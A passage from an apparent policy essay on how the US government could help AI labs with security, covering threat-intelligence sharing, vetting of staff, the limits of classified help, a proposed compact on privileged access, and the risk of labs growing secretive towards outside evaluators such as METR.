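Some defences depend on information that companies can't get on their own. A lab can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't find out whether a foreign service recruited him at university. The government sometimes can, and it may also know that a particular group is preparing to attack a lab or has already got into a supplier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recommended sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. In her Senate testimony of 22 April, Toner (2026) preferred such broad measures to narrow ones against distillation, which could hurt American companies commercially or draw resources away from other threats. The November House report also makes recommendations on sharing threat information.

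But the quality of the help depends on the agencies giving it, and McMaster thinks they are far behind. Much of what they know is classified, so a lab needs cleared staff to receive it and may not be able to tell its engineers why they should change something. Vetting is harder still, because a government that checks a lab's applicants gains some influence over whom the lab hires, and engineers with family abroad would probably face most of the delays and mistakes. Letting labs request checks on only the few people with the most sensitive access would do less harm.

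Government help also would not resolve most of the employees' complaints. Even if the FBI had told OpenAI in 2022 exactly which intelligence service wanted its research, anyone with access to the monorepo could still have read about unrelated projects, and only OpenAI could change that. Feith's compact addresses this by offering the government's help in return for standards on privileged access, but without penalties it depends on the labs keeping their side.

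Closer cooperation could make the labs more secretive towards everyone else. Toner told the senators that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that nondisclosure agreements stop its researchers from discussing parts of their work. A compact could set out what outside evaluators may publish, before a lab starts treating their findings as secrets to protect from spies.
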